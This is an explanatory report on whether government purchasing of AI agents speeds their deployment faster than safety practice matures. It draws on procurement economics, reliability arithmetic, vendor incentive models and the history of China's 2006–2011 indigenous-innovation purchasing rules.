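# Does state purchasing speed up the deployment of AI agents faster than safety practice can mature?

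## What does it mean for a state to buy an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems with limited human input. Public bodies have begun to buy agents for office work. *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026), an article in the trade news outlet PYMNTS, gives permits, benefit claims and document checks as examples. Some governments tell their agencies to buy early, so that sellers have customers and a market can form. Critics of that policy worry that public money will bring agents into use before anyone knows how to make them dependable. Nobody has directly measured whether this happens with agents, so it helps to clarify what a state does when it buys one and what evidence would support the worry.

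Suppose a claimant sends a disability benefits office a form, two letters from a doctor and a bank statement. Older software could only pull the text out of those documents. An agent also looks up the claimant's record, checks the income against the rules, emails the doctor about a missing date and drafts a decision. If the office allows it, the agent then issues the decision and sets up the payment.

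An agent's permissions determine which systems it can read, which it can change, and which steps need a person's approval. For example, in February 2026 Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs planned a trial of a tool that reads claims documents, and committed that trained staff would still make the decisions, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, a running record of what the department publishes about its AI.

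Reliability means how consistently a system does its task correctly across repeated runs, changed conditions and long sequences of steps. Long sequences are a particular problem for agents because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and nobody catches them, it will process a twenty-step claim without error about 82% of the time (0.99^20) and a fifty-step claim about 60% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their own mistakes, so this calculation is simplified, but it shows why a good demonstration on a short task gives a buyer only weak evidence of how an agent will perform on a long one.

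### Paying for research and creating a buyer

Public procurement is the purchase of goods, works and services by public bodies under set rules. Edler (2023), in *Demand, public procurement and transformation*, puts it at about 15% of GDP on average in EU countries, compared with roughly 1% for public spending on research and development (R&D). Edquist and Quinot (2025) give 18% for Germany and Japan and 25% for Bangladesh. Much of this spending is routine. Edquist (2015), in *Innovation-related Public Procurement as a Demand-oriented Innovation Policy Instrument*, lists pens, towels and trains among states' off-the-shelf purchases.

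A government that wants more of a technology can lower the cost of developing it through research grants, R&D tax credits or university funding, which economists call technology-push. It can also raise the reward for developing it by making sure that somebody will buy it, which they call demand-pull. *Public Procurement as an Innovation Policy*, a research review by Chiappinelli, Giuffrida and Spagnolo (2023), counts procurement among the main instruments of demand-pull. A technology that disappoints after a government has bought it may already be handling real cases in an office, whereas a failed research project usually ends in the laboratory.

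*Public procurement and innovation* (Edler and Georghiou, 2007) argued that governments had overlooked demand as a source of innovation, and the modern case for demand-pull purchasing owes a good deal to it. The paper separated general from strategic procurement. In general procurement, agencies buy what they need and consider innovation when they write tenders and compare bids. For example, a benefits office might give extra points to bidders with new ways of clearing its backlog. In strategic procurement, the state encourages demand for a particular technology to stimulate the market for it. A ministry would be doing this if it told every benefits office to buy an agent so that the country's agent companies had customers. The worry about haste applies most naturally to strategic procurement, because the ministry has a reason to buy that does not depend on whether the agent is ready for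 the office's work.

Edler and Georghiou proposed several ways that public purchasing can help a technology advance, which Krieger, Prüfer and Strecke (2026) restate in *Additional Award Criteria in Public Procurement Tenders and Firms' Innovation Performance Heterogeneity*. Public orders give firms a market large enough to scale up for, raise the expected return on an innovation and lower its risk, and narrow the gap between what sellers and buyers know about each other.

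Chiappinelli and colleagues write that a government that acts as an early user can take on the risks of deploying new and unproven technology. Taking on those risks is the purpose of the policy, but when the technology is an agent that handles benefit claims, some of the risk passes to the claimants, who did not agree to take it on.

Edler generally favours demand-side policy but acknowledges that demand subsidies are hard to time. A subsidy that comes too early may push a technology onto the market before it is mature, while one that comes too late or lasts too long gives suppliers a windfall. He warns that in either case innovation may slow down afterwards, because the subsidy has removed the pressure to innovate.

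### What the buyer gets to see

A state can pay for an agent in several ways, and the choice affects how much it can find out about the agent. The table shows what it can usually find out when the contract adds no special inspection rights.

| Form of purchase | What the state pays for | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The right to run a copy of the software, usually for a set term | How a fixed version behaves, on the buyer's own machines and as often as it likes; rarely the training data or source code |
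| Subscription | Access to a service that the seller runs | Its own inputs, the outputs, and whatever logs the seller provides |
| Payment per result | Each completed unit, such as a processed claim | The results, if the buyer has its own way of checking them |
| Research contract | Work towards a product that does not exist yet | Prototypes, test results, interim reports, designs that failed |
| First purchase | Early use of a product with little or no sales record | Whatever the form of payment allows, but no other customer's experience |

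First purchase refers to when the state buys, and it can be combined with any of the forms of payment. The EU has a procedure for it called procurement of innovative solutions, in which a public body acts as lead buyer for a product that is not yet widely on sale.

An office that subscribes to an agent may be unable to rerun its past decisions. Suppose a claimant appeals in June against a refusal that an agent recommended in March. With a licence, the office can load the March version and run the claim again, even twenty times, to see whether the refusal was a fluke. With a subscription, it may have only the logs, because the seller may have replaced the underlying model in April. Under payment per result, the office knows how many processed claims it has paid for, but it will learn whether the agent processed them correctly only if it pays somebody to recheck a sample.

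Subscriptions and payment per result are the usual ways of buying a finished service, meaning a working service bought as it stands, in which the buyer pays for use or results and does not fund or direct development. (This is also where the suspicion arises that the seller who is first does better than the seller who is dependable.)

The state sees much more under a research contract. Chiappinelli and colleagues note that about 80% of US federal R&D contracts worth over $1 million are cost-plus, meaning the agency reimburses the cost of the work and adds a markup, so it has an interest in following the work closely. The EU's pre-commercial procurement is a staged contest in which at least two suppliers remain at the end. But no product reaches an office this way. Edquist does not count pre-commercial procurement as innovation procurement, because EU rules do not allow it to include buying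 the resulting product.

Buyers face a rough trade-off between learning about an agent and deploying it quickly. Under a research contract, the buyer learns a great deal but deploys nothing. A subscription can put an agent to work within days, but the buyer learns little about it. A licence offers a better combination of the two than the other options, if the office has the staff and machines to run its own tests.

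Advance purchases, which governments have used for vaccines, avoid part of the problem. The government commits to buying a vaccine before it exists, but only doses that work, and under the simplest contract it pays only if the regulator approves the vaccine. An advance purchase of AI agents would need a similar outside judge.

### Three claims in one

The criticism that state purchasing speeds up the deployment of AI agents faster than safety practice can mature contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

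One claim is that state purchasing raises deployment above what private demand would have brought. To test this, a researcher would count the agents at work and sort them by permissions, since an agent that reads files is too different from one that pays out money to be counted as the same unit. Counts of signed contracts and announced pilots are poor substitutes. Finding a baseline is harder. No private firm runs the state's disability benefits, so private demand gives no baseline there, and the researcher would have to compare agencies ordered to buy early with similar agencies that were not, before and after the order. For work that both sectors do, such as answering routine emails, private organisations of similar size can serve as the baseline.

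State purchasing might also increase deployment outside government. Edler reports a survey of 800 UK firms that supply the public sector. Among firms that sold an innovation to a public body first, almost 80% went on to sell it to other public customers, 55% to private customers and 25% abroad. These figures suggest that public purchases help innovations spread, but some of the later sales would have happened anyway, and we can't tell from the survey how many.

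The next claim is that deployment is moving faster than safety practice, meaning the testing, standards, audits, monitoring and incident reporting that show whether a system is fit to use. Some rough figures exist on this.

PYMNTS reported in October 2026 that more than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot AI agents, while fewer than a third have oversight frameworks and fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching an agent off. These figures give some support to the claim that state purchasing speeds up deployment faster than safety practice can mature, but they only compare planned pilots with written policies. Agencies with pilots planned for next year still have time to write a shutdown procedure, and existing procedures may never have been tested.

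Better measures would be the share of agents in use that have passed tests suited to their permissions, the number that outside auditors have examined, and the failure rate on each task over repeated runs. Each figure needs to be compared with earlier ones to show whether deployment is outrunning safety practice. The failure rate also needs a human baseline, because clerks make mistakes too.

Failure rates are slow to collect. Virginia used agentic AI on its regulatory documents and cut permit processing times by nearly 80%, according to PYMNTS. An agency can read processing times off its own system, but it has to recheck a sample of permits to get an error rate. Agencies' public commitments are not a stable source either. When the Australian veterans' department rewrote its statement in February 2026, it dropped earlier commitments to monitor AI access and usage and to review the statement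 every year, according to the APS AI Tracker.

The remaining claim is that state purchasing causes the gap between deployment and safety practice. Safety practice could instead lag behind agents everywhere, in banks as much as in ministries, in which case state purchasing would not be the cause. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 agents are in use and 400 of them, or 40%, have passed tests suited to their permissions. A purchasing programme adds 200 more. If 20 of the new agents have passed such tests, the share falls to 35%. If 150 have, it rises to about 46%, and the programme has both sped up deployment and narrowed the gap.

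The direct effect therefore depends on whether the agents that the state brings into use are less well tested than those already in use. Purchasing can also affect a seller's other customers indirectly, because a seller that has to pass a government test may ship the tested version to everyone, while a seller rushing to meet a government deadline may ship everyone the rushed version. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of failure rates between purchases that carried testing conditions and similar purchases that did not.

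### Why patents and R&D spending are the wrong measures

Economists have long studied how public purchasing affects innovation, but their results may not carry over to AI agents. Chiappinelli and colleagues reviewed this research and found some evidence that purchasing spurs innovation. The innovations tend to be incremental, and the effect seems strongest for new, small and financially constrained firms, and possibly in poorer economies that are catching up. The buyer's skill matters too. In one study they cite, Decarolis and colleagues found that US military research contracts produced markedly fewer patented inventions after a manager at the contracting agency died. Overall, the reviewers judged the evidence too thin to settle any of the questions they set out to answer.

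Chiappinelli and colleagues find that the effects of public purchasing are incremental, which they read as a sign that it spreads technology more than it produces breakthroughs. This mildly supports the claim that state purchasing speeds up deployment, but they infer it from the kind of innovation that firms report, not from a count of users. They also define public procurement of innovation as ordering a product that does not yet exist, and the instruments they review do not include licences, subscriptions or payment per result. An office that subscribes to an existing agent falls outside that definition, though it fits Edler's broader one, which includes products that already exist but have not yet found a first buyer or enough users.

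The larger difficulty is that many of the studies rely on patents, which researchers treat as a sign of how much invention is going on. A company can sell the same agent to fifty agencies without filing a new patent, so patent counts may not reflect a rush of deployment. A patent office also rewards an invention for being new, so an agent that mishandles one in five of the claims it processes can still have a valid patent.

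R&D spending is no better for this purpose. It is an input, and the same increase could pay for a bigger testing team or a rush to add features.

Chiappinelli and colleagues come closest to discussing AI agents in a footnote on Chinese firms that develop facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues found that firms with public contracts went on to innovate more, for both commercial customers and the government. A count of innovations does not show how often the resulting systems identified the wrong person.

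Some recent work uses sales instead, which at least reflect what customers buy. Krieger and colleagues matched a representative survey of German firms with records of the public tenders they had won. Firms that won tenders decided on price alone had, on average, 11.7% lower turnover from new or improved products and 4.7% higher turnover from established ones. Krieger and colleagues, who are interested in innovation, see this as a drawback of buying on price. An office choosing an agent to handle its benefit claims might prefer an established product, since it has at least been in use long enough for people to find its faults.

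## Why might buying a finished service reward early deployment over reliability?

People find a product's faults by using it, which takes time. A company can speed this up by paying testers, or release the product early and leave its customers to find the faults. Long before AI agents existed, economists worked out how a buyer can unintentionally push a seller towards early release.

### Paying for what can be measured

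Commercial construction contracts commonly include a bonus for finishing on time, but homeowners rarely offer their builders one, although building work often runs late and anyone can check a date. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, attributed the difference to how well the customer can check the rest of the work. A company that commissions an office block can specify and monitor quality. A homeowner also wants attention to detail and good advice but cannot measure them, so paying extra for speed may result in less of both.

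In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the customer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance, such as finishing early. The builder will put in a certain number of hours without any bonus, and he finds an hour of careful work no harder than an hour of hurrying. With no bonus, he doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he divides them as the customer asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him spend all his hours on speed. They assume that the job is worthless without some careful work, so the best bonus is zero.

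Real builders would not abandon careful work for a tiny bonus, and a more general version of the model allows for that. The best bonus for the measured task is then proportional to

V_measured − k × V_unmeasured

where each V is the value to the customer of a little more effort on that task, and k is the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each extra unit that goes into the measured one. Suppose extra effort is worth 3 on speed and 5 on careful work. If k is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, so a small bonus for speed makes sense. If k is 0.8, it gives −1, and the customer would do better to penalise speed.

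When a benefits office buys an agent, it can easily measure the price, the launch date and the number of claims processed, but not how often the agent makes rare, serious mistakes. Payment per processed claim is a piece rate, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay piece rates often also monitor quality closely. An office that pays per claim and never rechecks a sample of claims lacks that monitoring.

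A flat subscription fee pays no bonus for anything, but I think it solves less of the problem than the model suggests, for two reasons.

The builder in the model does some careful work without being paid for it, but a software company that answers to investors may not. Sellers also want to win the contract, so if the office chooses among bidders by price and launch date, they have a strong reason to offer a low price and an early launch even when the contract contains no bonus.

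Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A ministry could likewise buy the agent from one firm and pay a different firm a flat fee to test it. This helps find faults, but only the seller can design the agent to have fewer of them.

### What the contract leaves out

A seller can also reduce quality without breaking the contract. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies this problem by comparing services that a government runs itself with services it contracts out, using prisons as the main case. A private prison company can save money by hiring fewer or less qualified guards, and no contract can list every such way to cut quality.

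In their model, effort e spent on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers the quality of the service by b(e). Society does best when the contractor stops at the point where the last unit of effort saves just enough to cover its own cost and the lost quality, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The contractor keeps the savings and does not bear the lost quality, so it keeps cutting costs beyond that point, until c′(e) = 1. Suppose a seller could spend $100,000 reorganising its review team, which would save $120,000 but cause $60,000 of harm through worse decisions. The seller gains $20,000 and goes ahead, while society as a whole loses $40,000.

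The seller of an agent has many such opportunities. It can switch to a cheaper underlying model, employ fewer people to check doubtful cases, or run fewer tests before each update. Under a subscription it can usually do these things without asking the office. Cutting tests saves time as well as money, which improves the seller's chance of being first, an incentive that Hart and colleagues did not model.

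Hart and colleagues also argue that a contractor has at least as strong a reason as a public employee to improve quality, because it can bargain for a higher price in return, although it keeps only half of the gain. In their model, contracting out always lowers costs but may raise or lower quality. Quality is more likely to suffer where cost-cutting does a lot of damage and the contract cannot rule it out. For weapons, they think the buyer can deal with much of the problem by specifying how the weapon must perform.

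Specifying what a service must do only helps if the buyer enforces it. Hart and colleagues describe a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, that the company ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. According to the agency's own report, ESMOR told its guards not to share information with the officials on site, and it encouraged the agency to reassign an officer who had complained about the centre months before a riot there. The agency failed to enforce its contract even though it had people in the building. An office that subscribes to an AI agent over the internet sees less than those officials did.

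### What a demonstration can show

The easiest way to check an agent before buying it is to watch it work, but a demonstration reveals little about rare failures. The agent in the earlier example gets 99% of its steps right but finishes only about 60% of fifty-step claims without error. If the seller demonstrates it on five ten-step claims, that is also fifty steps, so the agent has about a 60% chance of a flawless demonstration.

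A much better agent, which gets 99.9% of its steps right, has about a 95% chance of a flawless demonstration. If a buyer starts out thinking it is equally likely to be watching either agent, a flawless demonstration should raise its estimate that it is watching the better one from 50% to only about 61%. Yet on fifty-step claims the weaker agent will make a mistake in 40% of cases and the better one in 5%.

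The seller can improve the odds further by showing only its best attempt. If it records the weaker agent attempting a fifty-step claim three times, at least one recording will be free of errors 94% of the time.

To be 95% confident that an agent fails on fewer than one claim in a hundred, a buyer needs to see it handle about 300 claims in a row without a failure, or about 3,000 for one in a thousand. Those claims have to resemble the office's real ones, and somebody has to know the right answer to each. Comparing prices and launch dates takes almost no effort, so a busy office will be tempted to choose on those instead.

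### The advantage of being first

A seller that wins the first contract also has a better chance of winning the next one. It can show later buyers a sales record, and a buyer that has already trained staff and connected its records to one agent would have to pay to change. Economists call this a switching cost.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe how sellers compete hard for the first sale, often with very low prices, because they expect to earn more from the customer later. This can work out well if competition is strong enough that the low opening price passes those later profits to customers in advance. But Farrell and Klemperer think it more often leads to higher prices overall and fewer opportunities for new sellers. Benefit claims pose a further difficulty, because the office gets the opening discount while claimants bear the consequences of mistakes.

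Recent US federal deals began with low opening prices. In 2025, OpenAI offered agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, down from $191 per user per year, according to Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. (The GSA, or General Services Administration, negotiates purchases for other federal agencies.) OpenAI has since replaced that offer with usage-based pricing at half the normal rate until the end of 2028, as Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic has also moved to usage-based pricing, at a 40% discount, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Agent products have opening offers too, with GSA announcing discounts of up to 80% on agents from a company called CORAS until September 2027.

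These prices fit the pattern that Farrell and Klemperer describe, but they don't prove that the sellers have locked anyone in. Agencies could get several companies' models at nominal prices at the same time, and OpenAI's new deal requires no minimum spending. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the danger comes from habit rather than technology. She told a webinar that most people stay with the system they have because moving is such a hassle, FedScoop reported.

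Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, analysed more than 550 mainframe computer purchases by US federal agencies between 1972 and 1983. Agencies tended to buy again from a supplier whose machines they already had, and the size of the earlier investment made little difference.

IBM was an exception. Agencies with its newer 360 and 370 machines, which had compatible upgrades, returned to IBM about as often as other suppliers' customers returned to those suppliers. Agencies that had only older IBM machines, with few compatible upgrades, treated IBM almost like a new supplier. This suggests that compatibility accounts for a good part of the first supplier's advantage, so a state that can easily move its records and workflows from one agent to another should be less tied to its first choice. However, Greenstein could not fully separate switching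 costs from satisfaction, and some agencies may have returned to a supplier simply because it was good.

The state could ignore switching costs when it compares bids, so that later sellers compete on equal terms. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, found that the benefit depends on whether agencies already use the better supplier. Suppose an agency's current supplier has costs of 10, a rival has costs of 11, and the switching cost is 3. The current supplier can charge almost 14 if the agency counts the switching cost, but has to stay just under 11 if the agency ignores it.

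The result reverses if the office already uses the costlier supplier. If it counts the switching cost, it stays and pays about 13. If it ignores the switching cost, it moves to the cheaper supplier at a price of about 11 and spends 3 on the move, for a total of about 14. Cabral and Greenstein's suppliers differ only in cost, but an agent that makes more mistakes also costs more once the office counts the mistakes. A state that has put a poor agent in most of its offices will therefore find it expensive either to keep or to replace, which is a reason to be careful about the first purchase.

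### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a contract will bring the winning seller a profit of $10 million, and a bad failure by the agent would do $40 million of harm to claimants and the state. A seller that releases now has a 60% chance of winning the contract and, if it wins, a 10% chance of a bad failure. A seller that waits spends $0.5 million on testing, whether or not it wins. Its chance of winning falls to 50%, because some buyers will have signed with a rival, but its chance of a bad failure if it wins falls to 1%.

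Let L be the share of the harm that the seller has to pay for. Its expected profit in millions is

- 0.6 × (10 − 0.1 × 40L) = 6 − 2.4L if it releases now
- 0.5 × (10 − 0.01 × 40L) − 0.5 = 4.5 − 0.2L if it waits

Waiting is more profitable only if 2.2L is greater than 1.5, meaning the seller bears more than about 68% of the harm. The table shows the expected profit at different levels of liability, along with a harsher case in which waiting cuts the chance of winning to 30%.

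| Seller's choice | Bears no harm | Bears half | Bears all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $6.0m | $4.8m | $3.6m |
| Wait, 50% chance of winning | $4.5m | $4.4m | $4.3m |
| Wait, 30% chance of winning | $2.5m | $2.4m | $2.4m |

In the harsher case, the seller does better by releasing early even if it must pay for all the harm. Testing is still worth it for society, because it costs $0.5 million and cuts the expected harm from a contract by $3.6 million.

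If the state refunded the $0.5 million cost of testing, waiting would become more profitable than deploying early at 45% liability instead of 68%, but in the harsher case even full liability would not be enough. Cost-plus research contracts already refund testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that the economists Laffont and Tirole explain cost-plus contracts partly by buyers' concern for quality.

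When being late costs so much, the buyer has to change the odds of winning. The surest way is to bar any bid whose agent has not passed a required test. An untested release then has no chance of winning, while a seller who waits still has a reason to bid, because it expects a profit of at least $2.4 million even at the lower odds. The drawback for the state is that its backlog of claims keeps growing until an agent passes.

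### Repeat business and reputation

Sellers who want to stay in business have a reason to be careful even if no contract makes them pay for harm. Hart and colleagues note that when many similar contractors are available, a government can replace one that does a bad job. The risk of losing future business then works like liability. In the example, a seller with a 50% chance of winning would wait if a bad failure cost it more than about $27 million in future profit, the profit on nearly three such contracts.

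A large AI company with thousands of customers could easily lose that much, but a start-up worth $15 million can't lose more than $15 million.

Reputation also depends on buyers finding out about failures. If the state traces only half of all failures to the agent, even full liability is effectively 50%, below the 68% needed to make waiting worthwhile for the seller. Wrong refusals may come to light when claimants appeal, but people who are overpaid seldom complain. The threat to leave must also be credible, and it may not be once the office has built its work around one agent. Repeat business therefore disciplines sellers best where failures are visible, other buyers hear about them and changing supplier is easy.

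Hart and colleagues expect competition to work well for schools, because parents can judge a school and move their children, but less well for hospitals, whose patients often can't tell whether they received poor care. A disability claimant can't judge the agent that handles the claim or take the claim elsewhere, so the office has to do both on the claimant's behalf.

### Buyers who test

Customers of commercial builders pay for speed and still get sound buildings because they can specify and monitor the work. A state that tests agents well could also reward speed safely. In the example, even if sellers pay for none of the harm, a seller who expects a 50% chance of winning by waiting will wait once the state's tests push an untested agent's chance below 45%.

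Testing works when the buyer can afford it, the test resembles the job, and the office keeps using the version that was tested. Few local offices can check 3,000 claims, but a central agency could do it once for all of them. Sellers may also prepare for the test instead of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. An agent's developer who knows the test claims in advance faces the same temptation, so the buyer needs new claims for each test. A subscription seller can replace the model a month after passing, so the office has to repeat the test after each significant update.

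The report later covers evidence from other industries on whether such payment and testing conditions have made sellers deliver more reliable products.

### Learning from use

The most serious objection is that agents may become reliable through early deployment. Some faults are too rare for any affordable test to find. If an agent mishandles one claim in 10,000 because of an unusual form, a test of 300 claims will miss that fault 97% of the time. An office that processes 10,000 claims a month has a 63% chance of encountering it in the first month. If the seller then fixes it for every customer, early use has made all of them safer. GSA makes a modest version of this argument for its own deals, saying that agencies wanted to be able to try new technology.

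Learning from a mistake requires somebody to notice it, the office to report it and the seller to correct it. Learning this way also does much less harm when mistakes can be undone. If an agent asks a doctor for the wrong date, the office can send another email. If the agent stops a disabled person's payments, the person may miss the rent before anyone corrects the record.

The case for learning from use is strongest when the agent starts with few permissions and few claims. If a clerk reviews each draft decision before it goes out, the seller learns about the agent's faults from the clerk's corrections, and few of the errors reach claimants. If harm rises in proportion to the number of claims, trying the agent from the worked example on one claim in twenty cuts the expected harm from $4 million to $0.2 million, which is less than the $0.5 million cost of testing. However, a smaller trial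 will also take longer to reveal the rarest faults.

Such a trial also weakens the reason to rush, because a seller can win an early contract and a sales record without first claiming that its agent is ready for everything. If the state runs the trial with two suppliers, neither gets a decisive lead from it. But the office needs to keep enough experienced clerks to tell when the agent is wrong. If it lets them go as soon as the agent arrives, it loses its means of learning from the agent's mistakes just as they start to affect claimants.

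## What did China's indigenous-innovation purchasing rules do before they were withdrawn?

Between 2006 and 2011, under a policy it called indigenous innovation, China's government told public bodies to favour new products that Chinese firms had built on Chinese-owned technology. The aim was to give those firms customers for technology that few others had bought. The rules are a close precedent for a state that buys early to build a market, but their effects are hard to establish because most of the evidence concerns patents. A related electric-vehicle programme, which outlasted the rules, left better evidence of how many products went into use and a little about how well they worked.

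### How a product got onto a list

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced the policy in 2006 as part of a science and technology plan that ran to 2020. Late that year, three ministries issued trial rules for accrediting products. Baden lists the conditions in *Domestic Innovation and Government Procurement Policies*, an article for the magazine of the US-China Business Council. A Chinese firm had to own the product's intellectual property in China or have the right to use it, and a Chinese company had to own the trademark. The product had to be highly innovative. It also had to be highly reliable, with a certificate from the national certification authority or one of its provincial branches.

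On paper, a product needed proof of reliability to gain a preference. This condition was in tension with the demand for novelty, because a highly innovative product has seldom been in use long enough for anyone to know how often it fails. The certifier could test a sample, but Baden describes no check on how accredited products performed after agencies bought them.

Rules issued in 2007 gave accredited products an advantage in tenders. When an agency chose on price alone, it gave accredited products a price margin of 5–10%. With a 10% margin, an accredited server priced at 1.08 million yuan would beat an unaccredited one at 1 million. When the agency also scored quality, it gave accredited products a 4–8% boost in the evaluation. If an accredited product cost no more than its rivals, the agency had to buy it.

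The 2007 rules also provided for first purchase, in which the government would buy the first units of a new product from a Chinese firm, university or research institute if officials thought it could have a wide market. Many such products had no customers for officials to consult, so the reliability certificate mattered most in these purchases.

In November 2009 the ministries invited applications for a national catalogue of accredited products in six fields: computers, telecommunications, office equipment, software, new-energy equipment and energy-saving products. Eligible products ranged from firewalls and financial software to wind-turbine blades (Warner 2015, *Patenting and Innovation in China*, RAND dissertation). After foreign companies objected to the ownership conditions, the ministries published a softer draft in April 2010 that would have accepted licensed foreign technology. The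 national catalogue never took effect.

Provinces and cities had already issued their own catalogues. Warner puts the number at 74 by January 2011. Baden counts 22 provincial and local governments with catalogues, so if both figures are right, some governments issued several. Local firms benefited from them. Of the 523 products in Shanghai's 2009 catalogue, only two came from companies with foreign investors, both of them majority-Chinese joint ventures. Most products in Wuhan's catalogue came from the city or the surrounding province.

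Even where catalogues existed, they affected only a small part of what the Chinese state buys. Li (2017), in *Assessing Public Procurement of Innovation as a Cross-domain Policy*, explains that China's Government Procurement Law covers only organisations that spend budget money. Their purchases come to about 2% of GDP, compared with Edler's figure of about 15% for all public procurement in the EU. The law excludes state-owned enterprises, although they buy most of the country's major industrial equipment.

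### Why the rules ended

The policy caused a trade dispute. Ahrens (2010), in *Innovation and the Visible Hand*, reports that US businesses ranked it their top policy concern about China, above the currency. In January 2011 President Hu Jintao promised during a visit to the United States to stop linking innovation policy to government purchasing. The finance ministry cancelled the 2007 rules from 1 July, and the ministries cancelled the accreditation rules over the summer. On 17 November the State Council ordered local governments to stop, by 1 December, applying any measure that linked innovation to purchasing, and to report back by the end of the year.

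Local governments complied unevenly. The US-China Business Council's *Status Report* (2014) found that 12 provinces had published nothing to carry out the promise by May 2014, and that seven local rules issued after the order still promoted indigenous-innovation purchases. One district of Ningbo issued a list of 114 preferred products in March 2013. Yantai gave its agencies points for buying such products when it scored their purchasing work. These points give officials a reason to buy that is unrelated to whether the product works. The Council lobbied for the repeal on behalf of US companies, so it had an interest in finding breaches, but it identified each local rule by place and date.

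According to Li, nobody had formally evaluated the catalogue policy when the government abolished it, and trade objections were the fundamental cause of the repeal. The repeal is therefore no evidence that listed products failed or that agencies bought them too early. It does show that trading partners can force a state to drop an openly discriminatory preference, at least at national level. Beijing kept its own version, and *China's Indigenous IP Policies*, a later article, describes programmes that still paid firms for holding Chinese intellectual property.

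Li found that the scheme was in trouble at home before foreign pressure ended it. The accreditation criteria were rigid and the procedures long. Science departments accredited the products while finance departments ran the tenders, and the two had little experience of working together. Agencies made only a handful of individual purchases, far fewer than the systematic buying the government had planned. The catalogues are a poor example of haste because, although the government wanted early purchases, checking products beforehand took so long that few followed.

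Ahrens had recommended that China separate accreditation from purchasing and replace product lists with national guidelines that set quality and performance levels. A list only records that somebody once approved a product, whereas a buyer can hold every delivery to a performance level, including later versions such as an AI agent with a new underlying model.

### What happened to patents

Warner asked whether the policy had made Chinese inventors more productive in the fields it favoured. He counted patent applications at China's patent office between 2000 and 2011. Patent offices sort inventions into classes, and Warner identified 263 that matched the favoured technologies. He paired each with the unfavoured class whose patent counts had moved most closely with its own between 1985 and 2005. The average correlation between paired classes was 0.976.

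He then used difference in differences, which compares the change in the favoured classes with the change in their partners over the same years. If the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any gap that opens after the policy begins is the policy's effect. Patent counts are whole numbers and can't fall below zero, so Warner used a Poisson model, a standard tool for counts that measures proportional growth. He also let each class have its own normal level of patenting.

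Applications rose more than fivefold in both groups between 2000–2005 and 2006–2009, but rose less in the favoured classes. The table shows Warner's estimates converted into percentages.

| Comparison | Favoured classes, relative to their partners' growth |
|---|---|
| 2006–2009 with 2000–2005 (after the plan) | 15% lower |
| 2010–2011 with 2000–2005 (longer delay) | 35% lower |
| 2010–2011 with 2007–2009 (after the 2009 notice) | About 20% lower |
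| Three years either side of an invented start in 2003 | 32% lower |

The last row checks the method by using 2003, when no such policy began, so a sound comparison should have shown no gap. Warner concludes that the favoured classes were already falling behind their partners, and that the policy had no economically significant effect on patenting.

This check also exposes a weakness in the pairing, because two series can be perfectly correlated and still grow at different rates. A class with 10, 20 and 30 applications over three years has a correlation of 1 with a class that has 100, 110 and 120, but the first triples while the second grows by a fifth. Because the partners were on different growth paths, they can't show precisely what would have happened without the policy. The gap around the invented start was also about twice as large as the one in 2006–2009, so one could argue that the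 policy at first slowed a relative decline, though Warner doesn't test that and the comparisons cover different numbers of years. The estimates support only the conclusion that any national effect was too small, or too hard to separate from earlier trends, for this method to detect.

All the favoured classes that Warner lists are in audiovisual technology, telecommunications and computing, so the result doesn't cover the wind turbines and heat pumps in the catalogue. China also tightened its novelty test for patents in October 2009, just before the national notice came out, which makes the final years harder to interpret.

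Warner also followed 45 firms whose products appeared in local catalogues between 2007 and 2009. Together they filed 147 more applications in their first year on a list than in the year before, but two firms accounted for 132 of those. The typical firm's count did not change. Averaged over two or three years, the group filed fewer applications than before, and only nine firms had improved after three years.

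Warner had no comparison group here because governments did not disclose which applicants they had rejected. The figures may reflect when firms filed patents more than how much they invented. Accreditation required intellectual property, so firms had a reason to file patents earlier, and Warner suspects some did. He also left out Huawei and ZTE, two of China's most prolific patenters, because their names in the catalogues didn't exactly match those in the patent database.

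Like the other patent studies, Warner's can't measure deployment or reliability. A researcher would need agencies' purchase and maintenance records, for both listed products and the products they displaced, to find out how many Shanghai offices installed a listed firewall and how many intruders it let through.

### What firms gained from actual orders

Appearing in a catalogue improved a firm's chance of an order but did not guarantee one. Studies of firms that did sell to the state are more favourable. Dai, Li and Chen (2021), in *Direct demand-pull and indirect certification effects of public procurement for innovation*, found that public procurement raised R&D spending, sales of high-tech products and access to outside finance in a sample of Chinese high-tech firms. Sun and Ye (2024), in *How Does Government Procurement Promote Enterprise Innovation?*, studied contracts won by publicly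 traded companies and also found that government purchases of innovative products increased innovation.

These results are compatible with Warner's. He counted patents under a preference that applied briefly and led to few purchases, while Dai and colleagues studied purchases themselves and measured spending and sales. A preference that rarely leads to orders could easily have no effect even if orders have a substantial one. Better firms may also win more contracts, in which case some of the apparent benefit of purchases would have come anyway.

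Dai and colleagues separated two ways a government order can help a firm. One is demand-pull. The other, which they call certification, is that investors and lenders treat the contract as a sign that the firm is sound and become more willing to finance it. Demand-pull accounted for most of the effect, but certification mattered more for small, young firms that were short of money. Wei, Wang and Bai (2026) likewise conclude that government purchases give Chinese firms a lasting reputation.

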